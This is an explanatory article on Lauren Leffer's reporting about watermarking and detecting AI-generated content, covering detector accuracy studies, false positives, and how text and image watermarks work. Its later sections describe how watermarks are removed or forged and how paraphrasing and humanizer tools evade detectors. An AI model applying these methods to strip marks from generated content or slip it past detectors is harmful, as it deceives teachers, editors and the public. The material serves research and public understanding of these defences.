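# Lauren Leffer's reporting on watermarking and detecting AI-generated content

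## What Leffer reported in August 2023

In August 2023 the science journalist Lauren Leffer published an article about AI watermarking in Scientific American, *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough*. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI system puts into the text, images, audio or video it generates so that matching software can later recognize the content. In late July seven AI companies had promised the Biden administration that they would develop watermarks or similar mechanisms. *The promise of watermarking AI content*, from the University of Waterloo, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Leffer argued that watermarking is "only a first step—and a small one at that", and that the risks of generative AI overshadow it.

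Leffer also reported the recent failure of a free OpenAI tool, released in January 2023, that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. OpenAI withdrew the tool on July 20, citing "its low rate of accuracy" in a notice at the top of *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). In OpenAI's own tests, the tool had labeled only 26% of AI-written texts as likely AI-written, and had given the same label to 9% of texts written by people. In the notice, OpenAI committed to helping users recognize AI-generated audio and images, but for text it said only that it was researching better techniques.

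Leffer was then a tech reporting fellow at Scientific American. She had previously covered breaking news on technology, science and the environment at Gizmodo, according to Talking Biz News. Before becoming a journalist, she worked as a research entomologist, a park naturalist and a curriculum developer, according to her Science News biography.

### Detectors, watermarks and provenance metadata

The tool that OpenAI withdrew was a detector, software that guesses from the content alone whether AI made it. OpenAI trained a language model to tell apart pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI. A detector works without help from the company whose system generated the text, which makes it attractive to teachers and editors. But it relies on patterns in the writing, which are often similar in human and AI text.

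A false positive is human-made content that software wrongly reports as AI-made, such as a student's own essay that the school's detector flags. In September 2023, a contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI was most definitely used in writing this article* (2023) described a call from a distraught master's student in Austria. A detector had flagged his thesis, and the university had given him one chance to revise it. If the software flagged it again, the university would expel him. If he had written the thesis himself, a false positive had put two years of study at risk. A false negative is AI-made content that software wrongly reports as human-made, such as customer reviews that a restaurant owner had a chatbot write and that a detector passes.

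Detecting a watermark involves less guessing because the company that runs the AI system deliberately adds the signal during generation. A program called a watermark reader then checks content for that particular mark. This only works if the company cooperates. A reader built for one company's mark will find nothing in an image from a system that uses a different mark, or none.

People can remove a watermark by changing the marked content until the mark is no longer detectable. A job applicant who has a chatbot write a cover letter and then rewords it sentence by sentence may remove the mark without knowing it was there. Forgery, which researchers also call spoofing, means adding an AI system's watermark to content that the system did not make. Suppose someone photographs a mayor accepting an envelope of cash. If the mayor's friends can add an AI company's watermark to a copy of the photograph,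 they can use it as false evidence that the scene never happened.

Provenance metadata is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how it was edited. Software can use the signature to check whether anyone has altered the record. Leffer's example is a phone that writes a stamp into each picture's hidden data when the phone's owner takes it, certifying the picture as real. She thought such records would be particularly helpful for identifying human-made content. A watermark on AI output cannot do this directly, because a photograph without one may be real or may come from a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

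### The argument of the article

Leffer begins with the harm caused by confusing human and machine work. Content mills can publish misleading articles and images in minutes, scammers can produce messages and voice mails faster than before, and students, job applicants and dishonest scientists can hand in AI output as their own. She also describes the harm of taking real things for fake ones. Bad detectors lead teachers and hiring managers to accuse honest people, and public figures can dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes, meaning AI-made video or audio of things a person never said or did. Leffer cites a lawsuit over a driver's death, in which Tesla's lawyers suggested that a real 2016 recording of Elon Musk talking about self-driving cars could have been a deepfake.

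Leffer quotes Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer science professor at HTW Berlin who studies plagiarism, on detectors: "Yeah, they don't work." Weber-Wulff and her colleagues had tested 12 detectors of AI-generated text and found that even the best were less than 80% accurate.

Leffer therefore turns to watermarking partly because few other options remain. Florian Kerschbaum, who studies data security at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, told her it was "pretty much one of the few technical alternatives that we have available", but said nobody could predict how reliable it would become. In the University of Waterloo piece, he welcomed the companies' promise but said that too many important questions were still open. According to that piece, watermarks are suited to labeling benign uses of AI because the content's creator has to cooperate, a limit that Leffer leaves mostly implicit. Someone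 planning a fraud has good reason to choose a generator that does not mark its output.

Leffer then explains how software embeds a watermark. In an image or video, it slightly adjusts the color of small clusters of pixels to form a kind of barcode that a machine can read but most people cannot see. It hides similar traces in audio. Text is the hardest case because it holds the least data, according to Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley. Small changes to thousands of a photograph's millions of pixels go unnoticed, but a paragraph has perhaps a hundred words, and a reader looks at every one. The text method Leffer describes avoids this problem by making the AI use a randomly chosen part of its vocabulary slightly more often, so the signal lies in the word counts of a whole passage.

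Kerschbaum called the task of building all this "a humongous engineering challenge". Leffer's article contains these requirements for a working system:

- People must not be able to perceive the mark. Farid's reason is that they could otherwise remove it easily.
- The mark has to survive ordinary editing as well as deliberate attack.
- It must not noticeably lower the quality of the text, image or sound.
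- The watermark reader needs protection, because attackers could use it to work out how the marking is done.
- The reader also has to be accessible enough for people to use it.
- Ideally all the widely used generators would share one protocol. Otherwise, Kerschbaum noted, people could use one company's tool to undo another company's mark.
- Somebody has to monitor and update the system constantly as people learn to evade it.

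Some of these requirements conflict. A stronger signal survives more editing, but it also changes more of the content. A public watermark reader lets a newspaper editor check a suspicious photograph, but it also lets an attacker alter a marked photograph little by little, checking after each change whether the mark is still there. Leffer points out both conflicts. She does not say how much robustness an engineer can gain for a given loss of quality, and Kerschbaum's remarks suggest that nobody knew in the summer of 2023.

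The article next discusses models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion and Meta's language model LLaMa. Leffer calls them open-source; a narrower term is open-weight models, meaning AI models whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Anyone who can alter a model can, in theory, remove whatever produces the watermark. Farid suggested putting watermarks into the training data instead, so that the model would learn to reproduce them, but he conceded that "it's sort of too late". Unmarked models were already in circulation, and training new ones would not recall the old copies. This seems to be the most damaging point in the article, because even a perfect watermark covers only the systems whose operators choose to apply it.

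Farid still thought watermarking was worth having. It "is not an elimination strategy", he told Leffer. "It's a mitigation strategy." He compared it to locking a front door: a burglar could still break the door down, but the lock adds a layer of protection. He had held this view before the companies made their pledge. In March 2023, he wrote in *Watermarking ChatGPT, DALL-E and other generative AIs could help protect against fraud* that marking and signing content would give "some measure of protection", and predicted a long struggle like the ones against spam and phishing. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* takes a similar position. It says the realistic aim is to make evasion harder so that people can identify most AI-generated content, and adds that watermarking will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

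The lock comparison is fair about effort, since most people will not bother to remove a watermark. It fits less well for detection, because a homeowner can usually see that a burglar has broken the door, while a watermark reader gives the same result for an image whose watermark someone has removed as for one that never had a watermark.

Leffer then turns to provenance metadata, better detectors and stricter moderation by social media sites and search engines as further layers of protection. Farid recommended the metadata standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which companies including Microsoft and Adobe were adopting. According to the author's note in his *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI*, Farid joined the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard. The article ends with James Zou, a Stanford computer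 scientist, and Weber-Wulff, who both trace the problem to society rather than to AI.

### What Leffer claims and what the experts claim

Several of the firmest statements in the article are Leffer's own, not the researchers'. She calls watermarking a small first step, says that getting every company to coordinate would be a struggle, and describes leaving the job to the companies "responsible for rushing the AI rollout in the first place" as "a fraught prospect". These judgments are reasonable, but she quotes nobody in support of them. The four people she quotes by name are all computer scientists at universities, and she quotes nobody from the seven companies.

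The gap matters most for Leffer's statement that an infallible watermarking system "seems impossible". Kerschbaum said only that nobody could predict how reliable watermarks would become, and Farid said that determined people would get past them. Neither remark amounts to a claim of impossibility, though Leffer does hedge with "seems", and no security measure is infallible anyway. Her sources give good support for the headline's claim that watermarking is not enough. She reports that every expert she interviewed agreed that watermarking alone would fall short, and the quotations from Farid and Weber-Wulff are in line with that.

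One of Leffer's own factual statements looks premature. She wrote that "recently passed" European Union regulations required companies to try to distinguish AI output from human work. She may have meant the EU's AI Act, which had not yet passed. About three months later, in Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start*, she described the act as "close to becoming law".

Leffer discusses how people might remove a watermark, or reverse-engineer one with the help of a watermark reader, but she never mentions forgery. Somebody who has worked out how a watermark is made may also be able to add it to other content. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* treats removal and fake watermarks as separate weaknesses. Removing a watermark leaves viewers about where they were before watermarks existed, while forging one puts a false label on something real. *On-Device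 Watermarking* (2025) warns that if people can reliably get authentic content tagged as AI-generated, the public will lose all trust in watermarks. In Leffer's own example, Tesla's lawyers could only suggest that the Musk recording might be fake, but a forged watermark on a copy of it would have given them what looked like technical evidence.

### Leffer's other articles on the subject

Leffer wrote about the same problem before and after August 2023. Early that year, for Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New AI-Detector Isn’t Great at Detecting AI*, she tried OpenAI's detector the week it was released and got inconclusive results for text she had just generated with ChatGPT. Later in August, in Scientific American's *ChatGPT Can Get Good Grades. What Should Educators Do about It?*, she told teachers that they had "no reliable tools" for separating AI content from human work. In her article on President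 Biden's executive order, from about November 1, 2023, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho warned that policymakers expected more of watermarking than was technically feasible. In January 2024 she interviewed Farid for Scientific American's *AI Audio Deepfakes Are Quickly Outpacing Detection*, and he said that no publicly available deepfake detector was reliable enough for him to use. A few weeks later, in Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*, she reported that existing detectors had done only slightly better than chance on Sora's videos.

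The six articles agree with one another, but their expert sources are not fully independent, since Farid appears in three of them and Weber-Wulff in two. The newer evidence in the series comes from the tests, nearly all of which were of detectors. Leffer reported no comparable test of a watermark.

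## Detectors: the study behind the article and later tests

Leffer's case against detectors rests mainly on a June 2023 preprint by Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) tested 12 free public detectors and two commercial ones, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck. The eight authors and a colleague each contributed six documents, for a total of 54 documents and 756 tests.

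Each contributor wrote one text in English, at roughly undergraduate level, and one in another language, such as Latvian or Spanish, which Google Translate or DeepL translated into English. None of these texts had been online, so no language model could have trained on them. ChatGPT generated the other four documents. The contributors left two unchanged, ran one through the paraphrasing tool Quillbot, and edited one by hand, mostly by swapping in synonyms and moving parts of sentences.

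Most of the detectors gave their verdicts as percentages. Under the strictest scoring, a verdict counted as correct only if the tool rated the right answer at least about 80% likely. The last column of the table gives the share of verdicts that favored the wrong answer, strongly or weakly. Verdicts that were neither correct nor wrong by these measures were unclear or only weakly favored the right answer.

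| Documents (nine of each) | Correct, strict scoring | Wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written in English | 94% | 2% |
| Human-written, then machine-translated | 69% | 11% |
| ChatGPT, unedited, first set | 63% | 20% |
| ChatGPT, unedited, second set | 70% | 21% |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 30% | 52% |
| ChatGPT, paraphrased by Quillbot | 15% | 71% |

The tools were good at recognizing human writing but much worse at recognizing AI writing, especially after someone had disguised it. Weber-Wulff and colleagues call this a bias toward classifying text as human. They think it is probably deliberate, and they prefer it in schools, where a false positive can lead to an accusation against an honest student.

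### Where the article departs from the study

Leffer wrote in Scientific American that even on the most lenient reading of the results, the top tools were "less than 80 percent accurate" at recognizing AI-written text. This is correct for the 12 public tools. The best of them, Compilatio, scored 74% under the strict scoring and 79% under the preprint's most lenient scoring, which gave partial credit for uncertain answers. Turnitin, which was not one of the 12, scored 81% under the lenient scoring.

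The description of the number is wrong, though. It measures accuracy on all 54 documents, including 18 that people wrote. Of the 36 AI documents, the best tools recognized 23 (64%) under the strict scoring. If hesitant verdicts count too, GPTZero flagged 33 (92%), but it also flagged nine of the 18 human-written documents.

Leffer's remark that many tools were about as good as a coin flip fits the strict scoring, under which five of the 12 public tools scored between 43% and 54%. Her statement about editing is also broadly right, since the share of ChatGPT texts that passed as human rose from about a fifth to about half after hand editing.

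Leffer's claim that all the tools "had a high rate of false positives" does not match the results. Eight of the 14 tools, including six of the 12 public ones, flagged no human-written documents. GPTZero was the only tool that flagged anything a person had written directly in English, and the other tools' false positives were all on machine-translated texts. Leffer may have taken the claim from the statement in the preprint's conclusion that the tools "too often present false positives and false negatives".

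In fairness to Leffer, 18 human-written documents are far too few to show that a detector is safe. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in ten would still classify all 18 correctly about 15% of the time. A university that checks thousands of essays a year needs an error rate much lower than one in ten, and a test of this size could not have demonstrated that.

Weber-Wulff and colleagues published the final version in the International Journal for Educational Integrity in December 2023, with the same title, tests and main figures. They added a scoring method that counts any verdict leaning the right way as correct, under which Compilatio got 43 of 54 documents right, just under 80%. They also added each tool's precision, the share of its flags that are right. GPTZero's was 79%, and all nine of its false positives came from its middle verdict, that a text "may include parts written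 by AI".

### What a flag is worth

The 12 public tools included the detector that OpenAI later withdrew. It flagged none of the 18 human-written documents, but it gave a definite, correct answer for only 54% of the whole set. Leffer had earlier tested the tool for Gizmodo, with similar results. It rated a fake news article that she had just generated with ChatGPT as only "possibly" AI-generated, and a CNET article written with AI assistance as "unlikely" to be. It produced no false positives in about ten tries on recent Gizmodo articles.

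In its own tests, OpenAI found that the tool caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human texts. The company ran these tests on what it called a "challenge set", so the rates on ordinary schoolwork may have been different. It also warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and was sometimes confidently wrong about human writing.

A false positive rate of 9% leads to many false accusations when most writers are honest. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of which a chatbot wrote. At OpenAI's rates, the tool flags 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 human ones, so about a quarter of the 107 flags are right. A teacher who acted on every flag would accuse about three honest students for each one who cheated, and would still miss 74 of the AI essays. If a chatbot had written half of the 1,000 essays, about three-quarters of the same tool's flags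 would be right.

Lowering the false positive rate helps more here than catching more cheats. If the tool still caught 26 AI essays but flagged one human essay in 1,000, the school would make about one false accusation instead of 81.

### The commercial detectors of 2025 and 2026

Two years after Leffer's article, some commercial detectors seem to have reached that level. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, drawn from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They had each of four AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a counterpart to every passage. They then ran all the texts through three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source detector built on RoBERTa, an older language model.

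Pangram wrongly flagged no human-written novels, résumés or blogs, and less than 1% of the human-written texts in every other genre. It missed at most 2% of the AI passages for any combination of genre and model. GPTZero, which had flagged half of the human-written documents in 2023, now wrongly flagged 0% to 2.4%, depending on the genre. The open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78%, so a teacher who picked a free tool at random could still have had the experience Leffer described.

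Jabarian and Imas also ran two harder tests. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was at most 2.5%, and it still caught most AI text, though it missed 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4. They then ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten texts in most genres. Pangram caught nearly all of the longer ones and missed few of the short ones.

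The study's design favors the detectors in some ways. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cutoff, the score above which a text counts as AI-made, separately for each genre and already knowing which texts were AI-made, which no school can do. This hardly matters for Pangram, which had no false positives and missed under 3% of each model's texts at a fixed cutoff of 0.5, but it matters a great deal for OriginalityAI, which missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts at the same cutoff. The human passages also came from public datasets that a detector company may have trained on, and none were student essays. Jabarian and Imas do not expect the results to last, because they see detection as an arms race.

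Tests from 2026 support the finding on false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) comes closest to a student's situation, because it used application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero both very rarely labeled these essays "AI". In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the same two detectors made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. General-purpose large language models may now work as detectors too. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that they have near-zero false positive rates and cost much less: $27 per 1,000 documents for OpenAI's Sol, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1.

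The evidence on missed AI text is much less reassuring. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal, published before ChatGPT, and had 23 model versions rewrite them. Each model reduced an abstract to key points, then expanded them into a new abstract. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it labeled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Pangram also missed more rewrites in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%).

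In the main part of their study, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on each company's earlier models and tested them on its next one. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that could be tested this way. They caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessors. The detectors had apparently learned the words typical of particular models, so they missed most of the rewrites from new models that used different ones.

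Training on every version did not fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialized detectors side by side, and together the detectors caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only about 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

These results cover one kind of text from one journal, and on September 30, 2026, Pangram retired the version tested. They still show that an advertised accuracy figure can mean little. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram advertised 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for version 3.0. Such a figure describes the models and texts in the company's own test, and a student or scientist may be using a newer model.

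At the school with 1,000 essays, if all 100 cheats used Muse-Glimmer and the rates for abstracts carried over, Pangram would catch about 20 of them and probably flag none of the 900 honest students. Its flags would be strong evidence, but an essay it passed could easily be AI-written. Leffer's description of detectors as "deeply unreliable" was fair in August 2023. By late 2026 it was out of date for false positives from the best commercial tools, but detectors still missed AI text.

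Institutions are acting on detector results. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review.

### Non-native writers and mixed text

A low average error rate can hide a high one for particular groups. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) summarizes the best-known example, a 2023 study of seven detectors on English-test essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, while texts by native speakers were rarely flagged. The usual explanation is that many detectors flag predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences.

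*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found the opposite pattern in Czech, where non-native writers' essays were on average less predictable than native speakers'. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported that its own detector had a significant gap between native and non-native writers of English only on texts under 300 words.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used far more data. It paired manuscripts by non-native English speakers with versions corrected by a professional editor. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, 13 openly available detectors had false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered the rate for one detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%, but raised it for another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%. The author and content were the same in both versions, so these detectors were clearly reacting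 to style. One of the paper's authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The test did not include Pangram or GPTZero, so it doesn't show how the strongest commercial detectors treat non-native writers.

Text that mixes human and AI writing is even harder to detect, and it is probably what many students and professionals now produce. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested none in 2023 apart from the hand-edited documents, and admitted that students were likely to go back and forth with AI in practice. The detectors now have a "mixed" label for such text, but it weakens their false positive record. On the old admissions essays, Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use. GPTZero's rose tenfold when they counted those labels and also accepted its less confident verdicts.

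Detection is difficult partly because nobody has settled how much AI editing makes a text "AI-assisted". Pangram applies the label only above a certain amount of editing, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* uses benchmarks that set a different threshold. A rule that allows AI for polishing but not for writing depends on that threshold. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors including Pangram and GPTZero on such a rule for peer reviews and concluded that it can't currently be enforced.

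### Audio and video

In later articles, Leffer extended her doubts to audio and video, on thinner evidence. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which a high school principal in Baltimore County, Maryland, seemed to make racist remarks. Farid told Leffer in Scientific American that the clip was "likely—but not certain" to be AI-generated. His unreleased software had classified it as AI-made, and he saw signs of splicing at five points in the spectrogram, a chart of a sound's frequencies over time.

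Splicing alone was not conclusive, because someone might have cut a real recording to shorten it or to protect a person's identity. Farid wanted investigators to consult several experts and to find out who had made the recording, when, and who had leaked it. He said only a handful of laboratories in the world could do such work reliably.

Leffer reported in Scientific American that existing detection algorithms performed near chance on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora. The result came from a quick, informal trial in February 2024 by Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, and his colleagues. OpenAI had not yet released Sora to the public and had shared only a few dozen sample videos. Sora was also the hardest case for a detector because it had just appeared, much like Muse-Glimmer for the text detectors of 2026. Lyu's result supports Leffer's point that detection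 lagged behind generation in early 2024, but it cannot show how well a video detector would do after its makers had trained it on Sora's output.

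## Watermarks: how they work and how they are removed or forged

Because engineers design a watermark's signal, they can calculate in advance how often a detector will mistake human text for watermarked text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Maryland, proposed a scheme for text that Leffer described in Scientific American as sorting a model's vocabulary into two boxes at random.

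### A new split for every word

The two boxes are a simplification, because the scheme sorts the vocabulary again before every word. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, on how well it would fit next. The watermarking software turns the preceding token into a number and uses it to start a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a favored list and a disfavored list, which researchers call green and red. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every favored token, and the model picks its next token as usual, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen.

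After "the", for example, the favored list might contain "large" but not "big", while after "a" it might contain "big" but not "large". The same preceding token always produces the same split, so a watermark reader can reconstruct the lists from the text without the model or the user's prompt.

The bonus has little effect when only one word fits. After "Barack", "Obama" scores so far above every other word that a small bonus for the others changes nothing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans every disfavored word, which might leave the model unable to write "Obama" at all.

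A later variant does use one fixed split, as Leffer describes. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) presents it as a simplification of the original scheme. A fixed split survives rewording better because changing one word does not affect the split used for the next word. But outsiders can learn it more easily because the model overuses the same words everywhere.

Writers constantly choose between words that would do equally well, and the scheme puts its signal in those choices. Sharadin (2023) objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that there is "simply nowhere to locate a watermark" in text. This is true of text that leaves no choice of words, such as a famous quotation, but not of text in general.

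Goedecke (2026) makes a milder version of the objection in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, arguing that people would notice almost any change to a sentence. But someone reading watermarked text never sees the sentence the model would otherwise have written.

### What the watermark reader calculates

The reader counts the favored tokens and works out how surprising that count would be in unmarked text:

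z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number that were on the favored list, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on that list. Unmarked text should have about γT favored tokens by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around γT, so z is how many standard deviations G is above γT.

If each word counts as one token and γ is 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain 100 favored words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the text has 140, z is 40 divided by 7.1, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which should happen with unmarked text about three times in 100,000. If a school checks 900 honest essays, the chance of at least one false accusation is roughly 3%.

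This rate should be the same for native and non-native writers, because the lists are random and don't depend on anyone's style. One exception is a text that keeps repeating a phrase, because the phrase may happen to contain a favored word. The reader can avoid this error by counting each repeated phrase only once.

Rewording weakens the signal quickly. Suppose a student changes 30% of the 200 words, scattered throughout the text. Each split depends on the preceding word, so the signal survives only where a word and the one before it are both unchanged, which is about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). About 70% of the words in that half are still favored, compared with 50% in the rest. That leaves about 120 favored words and a z of about 2.8, which is too low for the detector to flag the text. A threshold of 2.5 would catch it, but would also flag about six in every 1,000 unwatermarked texts.

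Short watermarked texts are hard to detect for a similar reason. If 70% of the words in a 25-word message are favored, z is only 2. At that rate, a text needs 100 words to reach 4, so a brief product review could go undetected even if nobody had edited it.

The measured signal was stronger than in these examples. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a small language model to generate about 500 watermarked passages of around 200 tokens each. The passages averaged 159.5 favored tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them without flagging any human text. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of tokens, such as when it repeated text it had memorized.

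They also had a second language model replace words in the marked passages. Replacing 10% of the words barely affected detection. Replacing 30% weakened the mark considerably, but it also tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the wording is under a language model. The replacement model dates from 2020, and a current chatbot could probably reword the text with much less damage.

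### Does the method have to stay secret?

Leffer wrote that a watermark's "exact nature must be kept secret from users", including which pixels or sound waves the software has adjusted and how. This conflates the method with the key. The method is the procedure described above, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published. The key is a secret number that a company can include when the software computes a split from the preceding words. Someone who knows the method but not the key cannot directly calculate which words the model favored.

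Security researchers usually assume that attackers know everything except the key. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) made that assumption when they attacked several text watermarks in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach with SynthID, its family of watermarks. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) described the image system's design in detail in *SynthID-Image*, but only trusted testers could use the service that checks for the mark.

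The two-list scheme can work without a key, so a social media site could run its own detector. Anyone could then see which words to change, but removing the watermark from a long text would still take many changes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that in the strict version, an attacker who knew every list and changed 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way would still leave a z-score of about 6.3. The version with a bonus would take fewer changes to defeat, because its text contains fewer favored words to begin with.

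Companies also cannot count on hiding a watermark's existence. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test that looks for a two-list watermark from outside. The tester varies the words before a choice and checks whether some of them always make the same option less likely, whatever else is in the prompt. The test can give false positives because a model's ordinary preferences sometimes produce the same pattern.

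Leffer was right that the list of favored words must stay secret for the watermark to be hard to remove, but wrong that the method must stay secret too.

### Images and sound

In Goedecke's simple example of an image watermark, twenty pixels in fixed places always share a color. A mark like that is fragile, because cropping the picture moves the pixels.

Gowal and colleagues instead trained two neural networks together. One adds the mark to a finished image, producing an almost identical copy, and the other detects whether an image contains the mark. During training, software alters the marked images before they reach the second network, and both networks adjust until the second can still detect the mark. A limit on how different the copy may look keeps the mark faint. The pattern comes from training, so it does not correspond to any simple list of pixels. The mark can also carry a short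 message, for instance to distinguish one image generator from another.

SynthID's developers tested whether the watermark was visible by looking at original and marked images side by side and trying to pick the marked one. They aimed to score within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Logos and black-and-white pictures were hard to mark invisibly because even small changes show in images with so few colors.

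Other schemes add the watermark earlier, in the random noise that many image generators gradually turn into a picture. The mark then affects the whole image, and a detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise.

Audio watermarks make small changes to the strength of different frequencies over time, too slight for a listener to notice. For text, SynthID uses a method related to the two-list scheme. According to Google DeepMind (2024), it adjusts the probability of each possible next token, and its detector compares the resulting pattern of scores with the patterns expected from watermarked and unwatermarked text.

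Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID beat the other image watermarks they tested on both picture quality and robustness. They set every detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, then measured how many marked images each one missed after changes such as resizing, compression and filters. They tested SynthID-O, a version Google offers to partners, and Google ran the comparison itself. The robustness figure is an average over ordinary edits, so it is weak evidence of how well the mark would survive someone trying to remove it.

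Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that the mark should also survive a screenshot. This only partly answers Sharadin, who wrote that photographing an image with a phone is enough to remove its watermark. A screenshot copies the pixels almost exactly, while a camera adds blur, glare and a change of angle.

### Removal

Two months after Leffer's article, Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland published results on deliberate removal. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, added random noise to marked images and had an AI model clean it up. The model restores what a picture normally looks like, and a faint watermark is not part of that. They also proved a limit on how well any reader can do after this treatment:

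e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√(2(1−ᾱ))) )

Here e₀ is the share of marked images that the reader misses, and e₁ is the share of unmarked images that it wrongly flags. W measures how far apart marked and unmarked images are, ᾱ falls from 1 toward 0 as the attacker adds more noise, and the function erf rises from 0 to 1. For a very faint mark, W is close to zero, so the two error rates must add up to nearly 1. A reader could catch every marked image only by flagging almost every unmarked one. Adding more noise also lowers picture quality because it destroys more real detail.

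In tests on 100 photographs and their watermarked copies, the attack reduced the detection scores of several faint watermarks to below 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It failed against Tree-Ring, a stronger watermark in the starting noise. To attack Tree-Ring, the group trained its own imitation of the watermark detector and looked for small image changes that caused the imitation to make errors. The same changes lowered the real detector's score to 0.14, meaning that it usually rated the altered watermarked images as less likely to have a watermark than unmarked ones.

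Feizi told Tech Brew, in *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?*, that an unreliable watermark "provides zero information". This goes further than his group's own paper, which describes a robust watermark as "a challenging, but not necessarily impossible task". It also seems wrong for ordinary use, because if few people forge watermarks, finding one is strong evidence that an image came from the system that adds it, even if many other AI images have lost theirs.

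Leffer's statement that an infallible system "seems impossible" got formal support in November 2023. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that nobody can build a "strong" watermark, one that an attacker cannot remove without seriously lowering quality, if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed version is still as good an answer to the original prompt.
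- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of them in a row can reach a wide range of other good answers.

The attacker then keeps making small changes and rejects any that lower the quality. Only a small fraction of all good answers carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would flag too much unwatermarked text. After enough steps, the attacker almost certainly ends up with a good answer that has no watermark. The proof does not require the attacker to know the key or even which scheme the company uses.

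The first assumption looks safe for text, since a chatbot can grade an essay, and it becomes safer as models improve. But the attack may change the meaning even though it preserves quality. It works for a student who needs any essay that would get the same grade, but is less useful to someone who needs a particular picture to stay as it is.

In experiments, Zhang and colleagues' attack reduced the average z-score for the Maryland text scheme from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, acting as a judge, only slightly preferred the original texts. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues call the attack a "proof of concept" that does not work perfectly.

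More recent attacks have removed watermarks that companies use. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MarkNull*, tested an attack on nine image watermarking schemes without access to any watermark reader. After the attack, the readers recovered 53% of the hidden bits correctly, when guessing would give 50%. A faster version took half a second per image. The attack also removed SynthID's mark from all 20 test images, according to checks by Google's Gemini, but with so few images, the true success rate could be as low as about 86%. Cao and colleagues also built a tool that defenders could use to recognize images altered by the attack.

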